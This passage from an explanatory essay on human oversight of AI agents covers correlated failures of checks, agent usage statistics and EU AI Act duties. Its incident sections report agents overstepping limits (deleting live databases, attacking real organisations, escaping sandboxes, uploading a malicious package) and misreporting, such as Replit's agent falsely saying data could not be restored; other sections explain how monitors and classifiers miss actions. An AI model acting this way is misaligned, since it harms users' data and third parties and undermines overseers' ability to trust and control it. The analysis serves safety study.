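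*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the rate at which two parties fail together divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence. Ghanem designed it for a model that writes flawed code and a second model that misses the flaw, but it also works for two checks. For the testers and the classifier, the ratio is 10.4% / 9.5%, or about 1.10. The pair can't miss more than the classifier misses alone, which caps the ratio at 1.16 in this experiment, so 1.10 is less close to independence than it looks.

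### Who has the last word

The rule above applies when either check can stop an action. The result is very different if a person can overrule the classifier. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier blocked, and had given the same answers, 137 commands would have stayed blocked, fewer than the 143 they refused without any help.

People would presumably look harder at a command they knew a classifier had blocked, so the real figure should be better. But they sometimes dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning for faults, such as letting a model pass by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the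 criteria for dismissing a warning.

Letting either check block an action also produces more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, together they wrongly block up to 4%.

### Why checks miss the same things

Engineers ran into this problem long before there were agents. Ghanem recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. Eckhardt and Lee had explained how this can happen: some inputs are hard for everyone. If *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₂(*x*) are the chances that two checks miss a harmful action *x*, the chance that both miss, averaged over all harmful actions, is

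E[*m*₁] × E[*m*₂] + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

The covariance is positive when the same actions are hard for both checks, and it can be negative when one check is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and Miller showed that if people deliberately choose different methods to get this effect, the pair can do better than independent checks would.

Several checks on an agent can miss the same error because they all lack the same information. A permission prompt that shows only a delete command doesn't show who owns the branch, so a second person who sees the same prompt can't judge the deletion any better than the first. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, concludes that people should count the independent sources of evidence that support an approval, rather than the monitors that gave it. An error in the request itself is worse, because every check that compares the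 agent's work with the request will miss it.

A checker may also miss an agent's mistakes because the two run on similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for how often accurate models agree anyway. The models in that study are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. Buying the checker from a different company helps only partly because, as Ghanem points out, companies train on much of the same public text. Conventional software differs more fundamentally from the agent. A program that compares a payment with a fixed limit can't misread the invoice the way a language model can, but it catches only the problems that somebody wrote a rule for.

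Checks also fail together when one relies on another, or on the agent. A person who reads the classifier's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. In a case Anthropic reported in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions on the real internet while stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic later gave the record to a monitor that reviews finished runs. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

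Monitors can still benefit from seeing an agent's reasoning. In another incident, the same monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the reasoning, can catch a model that hides bad intentions, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch one whose actions look innocent. An organisation that can afford both kinds of monitor should probably run both.

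### Gaps that a later stage can close

An agent can make up for a vague task by asking a question, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, if it notices that something is missing and somebody is there to answer.

A classifier can make up for an over-broad permission. For example, if an agent's credentials let it delete anything, the classifier can prevent damage by blocking each deletion the user didn't want. This works only if every route to the deletion passes through the classifier. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents made many of their unsafe changes through file edits that nothing checked.

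A sandbox can make up for a weak disposition, such as a model's tendency to take reckless shortcuts. The model may behave just as badly, but it can't reach anything that matters. However, models can sometimes escape a sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and had reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A reckless model is more likely than a cautious one to look for a way out, so when training fails to remove recklessness, the sandbox is also more likely to fail.

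### Gaps that stay open

A later check can't prevent what has already happened, but it may stop the damage from growing. For example, the owner of a leaked password can change it so that the leaked copy no longer works, but there is no similar fix for a leaked medical record.

Harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps can get past any number of checks that look at one step at a time, so a person or program has to look at the whole record.

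A later check can also have less information than an earlier one. Anthropic found this when it designed auto mode for agents that delegate to helper agents. To the classifier monitoring a helper, the main agent's instructions look like a user's, so a task that no user asked for would seem fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, and if it finds a problem, it warns the main agent but doesn't discard the results.

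### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS sells software to car rental companies. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its system for testing changes. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds.

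Anthropic already knew at design time that the model could behave like this. It had described overeager behaviour in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. Its internal log also includes a case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Claude Code's classifier has a default rule against that kind of search, but a runtime check protects only the products that include it, and PocketOS was using Cursor. Better training would have come with the model into every product.

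The hosting company, Railway, had also left a gap. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that people who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but that Railway deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same request directly.

At launch, the agent could reach a token (a kind of password for programs) that gave access to everything in the account. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that Crane said the token was in a file unrelated to the task. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that the company's product didn't make clear which one to choose. Crane had also written explicit safety rules into the project's settings, but they didn't stop the agent.

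No confirmation prompt appeared at runtime. Crane was watching from his computer and says he realised something was wrong only when texts about failing systems began to arrive. Closer attention probably would not have helped in nine seconds.

The same deletion removed the company's ordinary backups from view, so they seemed to be gone too. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of fires and hardware failures, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. By then, the disruption had lasted more than a day.

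Either a narrower token or a 48-hour delay alone would have prevented the loss. The delay leaves more room for error because someone only has to notice within two days that the database is gone. Nobody has to predict which credentials an agent might find, or recognise a bad command before it runs.

### Replit: eleven warnings

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software businesses. The agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

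Lemkin's team doesn't seem to have chosen the over-broad configuration that Wang and colleagues blame. According to SaaStr, Replit's apps at the time used one database for both development and live customer data, and Lemkin's team had never imagined this. So the gap arose at design time, and the users couldn't close it at launch because they didn't know it existed.

At launch, they warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing during a freeze. The warnings amounted to a single check because they all depended on the agent obeying. SaaStr says that Replit's product offered no way to enforce a freeze.

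At runtime, nothing outside the agent stopped the deletion. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway. He later said he shouldn't have relied on the agent's account of what had happened. A user who trusted the agent more might not have tried to restore the data.

### Anthropic's tests: one barrier

Companies measure how well a model can hack by using capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information on a practice computer and ask an agent to break in and find it. In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four such exercises, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

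The design-time gap was in the models, which Anthropic concluded had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Its audits before release hadn't revealed a problem this serious, partly because it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution and with signs of both simulation and reality.

Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The more cautious one practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. The other skipped those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the obstacle training a mistake.

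At launch, nobody confirmed that the test environment was sealed or stated in the prompts which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking because they would have interfered with the measurement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that switching them off is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

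At runtime, the agents worked for 10 to 34 hours without a monitor that could stop them. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but usually reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It found three of the incidents in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

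In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The repository's security systems removed it within an hour. This later check limited the harm but could not reverse it, because 15 real systems had already installed the package.

### Which missing layer would have helped?

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with other safeguards in place. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. Anthropic thinks the classifier would have prevented the harm in both cases.

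For an unreleased research model, the block rate was only 7%. At that rate, the model would have taken roughly 290 actions to reach the twenty blocks at which Claude Code stops and calls for a person. Anthropic suggests that the rate was low because the run looked very much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. If so, the model and the classifier would both have mistaken the run for an exercise.

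The wording of the task mattered at least as much for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reran the moments around the attack with small additions and counted how often the model kept interacting with the real company's website.

| Addition | Model kept interacting with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
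| Instruction in the prompt forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already treated it as real. The model had not accounted for whether it had permission. One sentence at launch would probably have made up for this weakness in its training.

Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter. It continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the situation was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a fix at launch that works for one model may not be enough for another, which is a good reason to have the sandbox as well. Anthropic replayed a few long runs from chosen points, so the results show how the models responded to particular changes rather than how often such incidents would happen.

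### Does a safety net make people careless?

People may take less care early on if they expect a later check to catch their mistakes. Safety researchers call this risk compensation. A user with a good classifier might write vaguer tasks, grant wider permissions and stop reading plans.

Anthropic's tests are evidence that confidence in one check can make a company careless about others. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the sandbox. Its confidence in that layer made it seem reasonable to run without safeguards, explicit limits or live monitoring. The sandbox was in most respects the earlier check, so trust in an earlier check can lead to neglect of later ones, as well as the reverse.

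Yan's experiment offers evidence about individuals. The people who put off their decisions by choosing "ask" were relying on themselves to make the later check, and that check was weak.

Other findings offer less direct support. Aquino cites research in which people accepted AI answers with little scrutiny, and a study in which managers reviewed documents less carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had written them. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. These studies concern trust in AI work in general, and none tests whether people become careless because a later check exists.

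There is also evidence against the worry. Many users were already bypassing permission checks before auto mode became the default. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off, so for them the classifier replaced something worse. Crane and Lemkin weren't relying on a strong later check either, although Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected".

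A check that catches a share *q* of harmful actions reduces total harm unless people's carelessness multiplies the number of harmful attempts by more than 1/(1 − *q*). For a classifier that catches 89%, attempts would have to rise about ninefold to cancel the benefit. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Even if harmful attempts also rose by 25%, the classifier would prevent far more harm than the extra work added.

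But carelessness at launch tends to produce vague requests, which the classifier handles worst. At the 19% catch rate from the tests by Ji and colleagues, a 23% increase in harmful attempts would cancel the benefit. The worry is therefore weak for obviously destructive commands and much stronger for misunderstandings.

Relaxing an early check can be reasonable. Skipping the plan review, for example, carries little risk if the agent works in a disposable copy of a project. It becomes a problem when people keep skipping the review after moving to live systems. A company could measure how often this happens by switching on a classifier for randomly chosen users and comparing how those users and everyone else word their tasks and set their permissions.

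### How incidents change the next version

All three companies changed their products or procedures after these failures, and the quickest changes were to defaults. Within days, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours whether a person or a program requested them, and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live data, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

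Replit's documentation now states that the agent can't modify the live database. The agent can still reorganise the development copy, and those changes carry over when the user publishes the app. Before publishing, Replit flags any change that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. This is a better time for a check than the middle of a run because the user can see the combined effect of the changes. The check still relies on the user reading the warning. For instance, if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in it is lost.

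Anthropic's changes covered all three stages. In training, it is adding more deliberately impossible tasks, in which the model is rewarded only for stopping. In testing, it has added recreations of the incidents to its standard pre-release audits. For tests that it or its partners run, it wants someone to verify that the environment is sealed, and it wants every prompt to set explicit limits. It also recommends phrasing a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if a configuration failure makes the claim false. At runtime, a new classifier can block an attempt to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a person.

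The new tests suggest that later models are safer. In 150 simulated runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic hadn't been tracking this kind of biased reasoning until it investigated the incidents, so it attributes the improvement to other changes in training. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is unsure how well the results predict real-world behaviour.

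A wrong diagnosis can lead a developer to apply a fix at the wrong stage. On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. If it had stopped there, it might have fixed the network settings and prompts without changing the models' training. Replaying the runs with altered evidence showed that Claude Mythos 5's stated belief explained less of its behaviour than it had seemed to. By September, Anthropic regretted drawing such strong conclusions from what the models wrote.

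Better runtime checks could make such incidents harder to collect. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions depended on people refusing or flagging them. Now that auto mode is the default inside the company, employees see fewer prompts and so refuse fewer actions. Actions the classifier blocks are easy to record, but those it wrongly allows will go unnoticed unless they cause visible damage. To keep learning from these mistakes, people would have to review a random sample of allowed actions.

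## How oversight is divided in agents now in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how people oversee agents day to day. The figures cover what users do, which may differ from the oversight that would protect them.

### Where the figures come from

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. In Claude Code, it can follow whole sessions, including approvals and interruptions. From the API, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it judged each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

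To protect privacy, a Claude model classified the records and Anthropic's staff did not read them. The company checked the classifications against internal data where it could. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

Anthropic measured the length of each turn, the period the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 1 in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth stayed steady when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that it reflects users' growing trust and ambition as well as the models' growing abilities.

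### Do experienced users monitor or give up?

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns after about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic's interpretation is that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. An alternative interpretation is that they get tired of approval prompts and stop checking.

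The increase in interruptions counts against the second explanation, since users who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Some of the increase may replace refusals, because users who have turned off prompts can no longer redirect the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead.

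That replacement probably can't explain the whole increase. Suppose experience changed only how often people chose automatic approval, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. For the rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in the others. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably differ in other ways too.

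They may watch more closely, but they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over seven months. That rise was over time, rather than as each user gained experience, but it makes the explanation about harder tasks more believable.

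Anthropic reports interruptions per turn, so if experienced users' turns last nearly twice as long as beginners', experienced users interrupt no more often per minute. Many interruptions also require no checking of the work. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. This group excludes people who left after a bad experience.

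Each explanation is probably true of some users. The interruptions make it unlikely that experienced users as a group have stopped paying attention, but the broad allow-rules that many users create look more like giving up. Anthropic's figures can't show how many people do each, because a turn without an interruption looks the same whether the user was reading every line or away from the screen. Researchers could test this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in automatically approved sessions and measuring how often experienced users step in.

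From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent needed less help, but staff may also have checked it less.

### When the agent stops first

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for each kind of stop, based on 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

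| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
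| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a quarter of Claude's stops are to clarify a vague request or get approval, the kinds of stop that would have helped in the branch case. Many of the rest are part of ordinary collaboration. Anthropic counts Claude's stops as an important kind of oversight, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features such as plan mode may also affect how often it stops.

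The count leaves out questions that Claude should have asked but didn't. Missed questions were the main problem in the experiments by Trinh and colleagues.

### A person somewhere in the process

On the public API, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

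Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound on human involvement. When it checked Claude's classifications, those that said nobody was involved were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes classified an action as involving a person when none was, for instance because the text included a message that somebody had written earlier. Even when a person was involved, they may not have approved the action or seen it. However, a customer might review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see, and the estimate would miss that review.

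The 0.8% is reassuringly low, but it still comes to about 8,000 actions in this sample. Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call. For example, the command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not a colleague has a copy.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who approve more actions automatically, may also set more of the complex tasks. But complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous. Writing a compiler in a sandbox could do less harm than changing one line of a live payment system.

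### What 17 developers said they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four kinds of oversight:

- Control in advance: choosing settings and writing standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives.
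- Joint planning: working out a plan with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code himself to show the agent what he wanted.
- Live monitoring: following the agent's log or reasoning and stepping in if it goes wrong.
- Later review: reading the changed code, running tests or asking another model to judge the result.

The developers set controls and planned with the agent before it started, then reviewed its work after it finished. They rarely monitored it while it ran, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers had already divided their work into small tasks. One developer said such tasks usually took from a few dozen seconds to a minute, which is close to the median turn in Anthropic's data and leaves little to watch.

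Developers often noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. This complicates Anthropic's reading of its interruption figures, because a user can interrupt an agent without having followed what it was doing. Correcting an agent partway through didn't always work, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers reviewed the result more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One who was working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is a reasonable way to divide attention as long as the prototype doesn't later become the product.

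### Four shortcuts

The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. This saves a lot of reading, but agents can depart from their plans or get a detail wrong while following them.

Others treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people made sure the tests captured every requirement. That is very hard to do, because tests check only what somebody thought to test, and in some cases the agent had written them. Tests also check the code rather than the agent's other actions, so every test could have passed after the agent in the branch case deleted colleagues' work.

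As a third shortcut, one developer skimmed the names and inputs of the new functions and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. This can show that an agent has built too much, but it won't catch a mistake inside a function that looks reasonable.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where the developer was least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents' models tend to make the same mistakes.

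Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. They are probably right that shortcuts are necessary, but they didn't measure how many errors developers missed with each one. Their sample was also narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had generous budgets and small tasks. People who give agents hour-long jobs may divide their effort very differently.

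### Short runs and fixed steps

Agents in other kinds of work often have much less freedom. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). They concentrated on the 86 surveyed systems that were in regular use or on trial. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields.

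Sixty respondents said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these agents, 68% take at most 10 steps and 47% take fewer than five. Coding agents, by comparison, often take more than 40 steps to fix a single problem. The interviews suggest that teams deliberately set low limits to get predictable behaviour and quick responses.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each step but can't change the order. Another agent investigates faults in live systems. It can read data and write a report, but it can't change anything, so an engineer has to decide what to do.

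These teams do much of their oversight at design time. They settle the steps before the agent receives a case, so the person who checks the result knows what the agent was supposed to do and has less to inspect. But the agent can't handle a case that needs a different sequence of steps. Pan and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade of capability for control.

They also found that 74% of systems relied on human evaluation, but only 31 people answered that question. The figure covers both experts who check answers during development and people who approve the agent's work in use, so it can't show how often anyone checks a running agent. Every team interviewed that used a model to judge the agent's answers also used human review. At least two sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal mistakes in answers the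 model rated as high-confidence.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, conferences and an online course, and companies could decline to take part. Teams with working, carefully controlled agents may have been more willing to talk. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### What agent products document

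*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines what developers disclose about 30 prominent general-purpose agents. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and corrections from developers, and did not test the agents.

| Documented feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
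| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

The points at which a human can check an agent's work vary by type of product. Some command-line agents, such as coding tools, ask before sensitive steps like editing files or running commands. Several browser agents, which operate websites for the user, ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Users of two other browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

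Business platforms divide oversight differently. An employee sets up an agent by choosing its tools, its limits and the event that starts it, such as the arrival of an email. On six of the 13 platforms, the agent can then run without human involvement each time the event occurs. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can work without it.

For an agent like this, one launch decision covers every later run. A poorly worded instruction affects every email until someone notices, whereas the same mistake with a coding agent affects one task. On some platforms, the customer can also stop a single agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing that agent from use.

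These findings differ greatly from those of Pan and colleagues, whose survey found short, supervised runs. Both can be accurate, because Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable set-up that each product readily allows, while Pan and colleagues asked selected teams what they had built. A company can buy a platform that permits unattended work and still require a person's approval.

Developers gave no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in the Index. Information was missing for 66% of the entries for business platforms and 60% for browser agents, compared with 44% for chat products. So the two kinds of agent that can work with the least human involvement were also the least documented. Some of these products may have good safeguards that their developers haven't described. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues contacted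 them.

Documentation can also make a safeguard look better than it is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Two minutes for each hour of agent work

At Anthropic, agents now produce more than their users can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees worked with interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

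Employees have responded with what the report calls meta-work, which includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the report, meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of work. If that is a share of working time, employees spend about two minutes on meta-work for each hour an agent works. Some of that time goes into building tools rather than checking agents.

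According to the Korean summary, the agents also wait for human input about 80% of the time in interactive sessions, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80% as a share of delays. Either way, people's attention limits how much the agents can do.

It is less clear that the waiting is a problem. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little. A company that treats all waiting as waste will be tempted to remove even the useful pauses in which people check the work.

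The report compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and code written by agents was deleted or reversed no more often than code written by people. This is encouraging evidence about quality, though limited, because engineers didn't adopt agents at random and reversals don't count undiscovered defects.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual because they work for the company that makes the agents. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Other companies may therefore face similar choices about who supervises agents, though the interviews were mainly about how jobs are changing.

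### What the figures leave out

None of these studies follows the same tasks from design to final review and records which check caught each error. Without such records, a company can see that its staff spend more time on plans than on live monitoring, but it can't tell whether they should. Anthropic's comparison of harm in manually approved and automatically checked sessions comes closest, but it covers only two kinds of runtime oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers publish measures of how well they oversee their internal agents. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data.

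The studies also have the same weakness as Anthropic's auto mode figures, because they didn't randomly assign people to different kinds of oversight, and people who choose different settings may also do different work. Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 offers a partial solution. People who started using Claude Code shortly before and shortly after the change should be fairly similar, so comparing their results could show much of the effect of the setting itself.

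The largest gap is in high-stakes fields. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and can often reverse a bad change. In medicine, law or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic's sample included agents that retrieved patients' records and moved reactive chemicals in laboratories, but the company couldn't tell which actions were real and which were simulated. The team behind the insurance agent also may not learn of a mistake until someone has lost money or a patient's approval has been delayed.

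## Who is answerable for each stage

Oversight of agents is least well documented in fields such as medicine and finance, where European law will soon require it for some uses. The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, divides the duty to oversee between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. When a company buys an agent, the deployer is normally the company rather than the employee who types the request. The Act's definition of a deployer, which the German technical association VDE quotes, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so they have no duties as deployers.

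### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

The EU AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, meaning those that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

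A provider that leaves a check to its customers must still decide what that check should be before selling the product. *Article 26*, from the same Commission website, sets out what deployers must do.

| Stage | Who acts | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Design time | Provider | Build in or identify oversight measures; enable overseers to understand, override and stop the system |
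| Launch | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions; choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; tell workers before using the system at work |
| Runtime | Deployer | Monitor the system; suspend it if it may present a serious risk; report serious incidents; keep its logs for at least six months |

Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants. The provider might design the agent to show the evidence behind each ranking and recommend that a recruiter check the rejections. The company would have to assign that check to recruiters who know how to judge the rankings and have the authority to overrule them.

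These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety certification. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies update their agents often, so whether an agent stays exempt may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

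### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The law firm Steptoe notes in *AI Agents* that the Commission considers them covered by the existing definitions. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives sifting CVs and managing employees' performance as high-risk examples. An agent used for these purposes is still high-risk if a person checks its results.

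Tidying a code repository isn't one of the Act's listed purposes. Even if the Act's oversight duties had been in force, they probably wouldn't have covered the branch case or the database losses at PocketOS and SaaStr.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) proposes classifying them by how the provider describes them. If the provider presents an agent as suitable for a wide range of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole system would count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring in both providers and deployers of agentic systems. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's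 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A customer can also become a provider, for instance by changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. A personnel department that sets up a general office agent to screen applicants could take on the provider's duties, although it can't retrain the model. The July regulation helps somewhat by requiring the original provider to share technical documents, give access for testing and tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. That last duty would be valuable for agents, since developers often know about a tendency such as overeager behaviour before their customers do.

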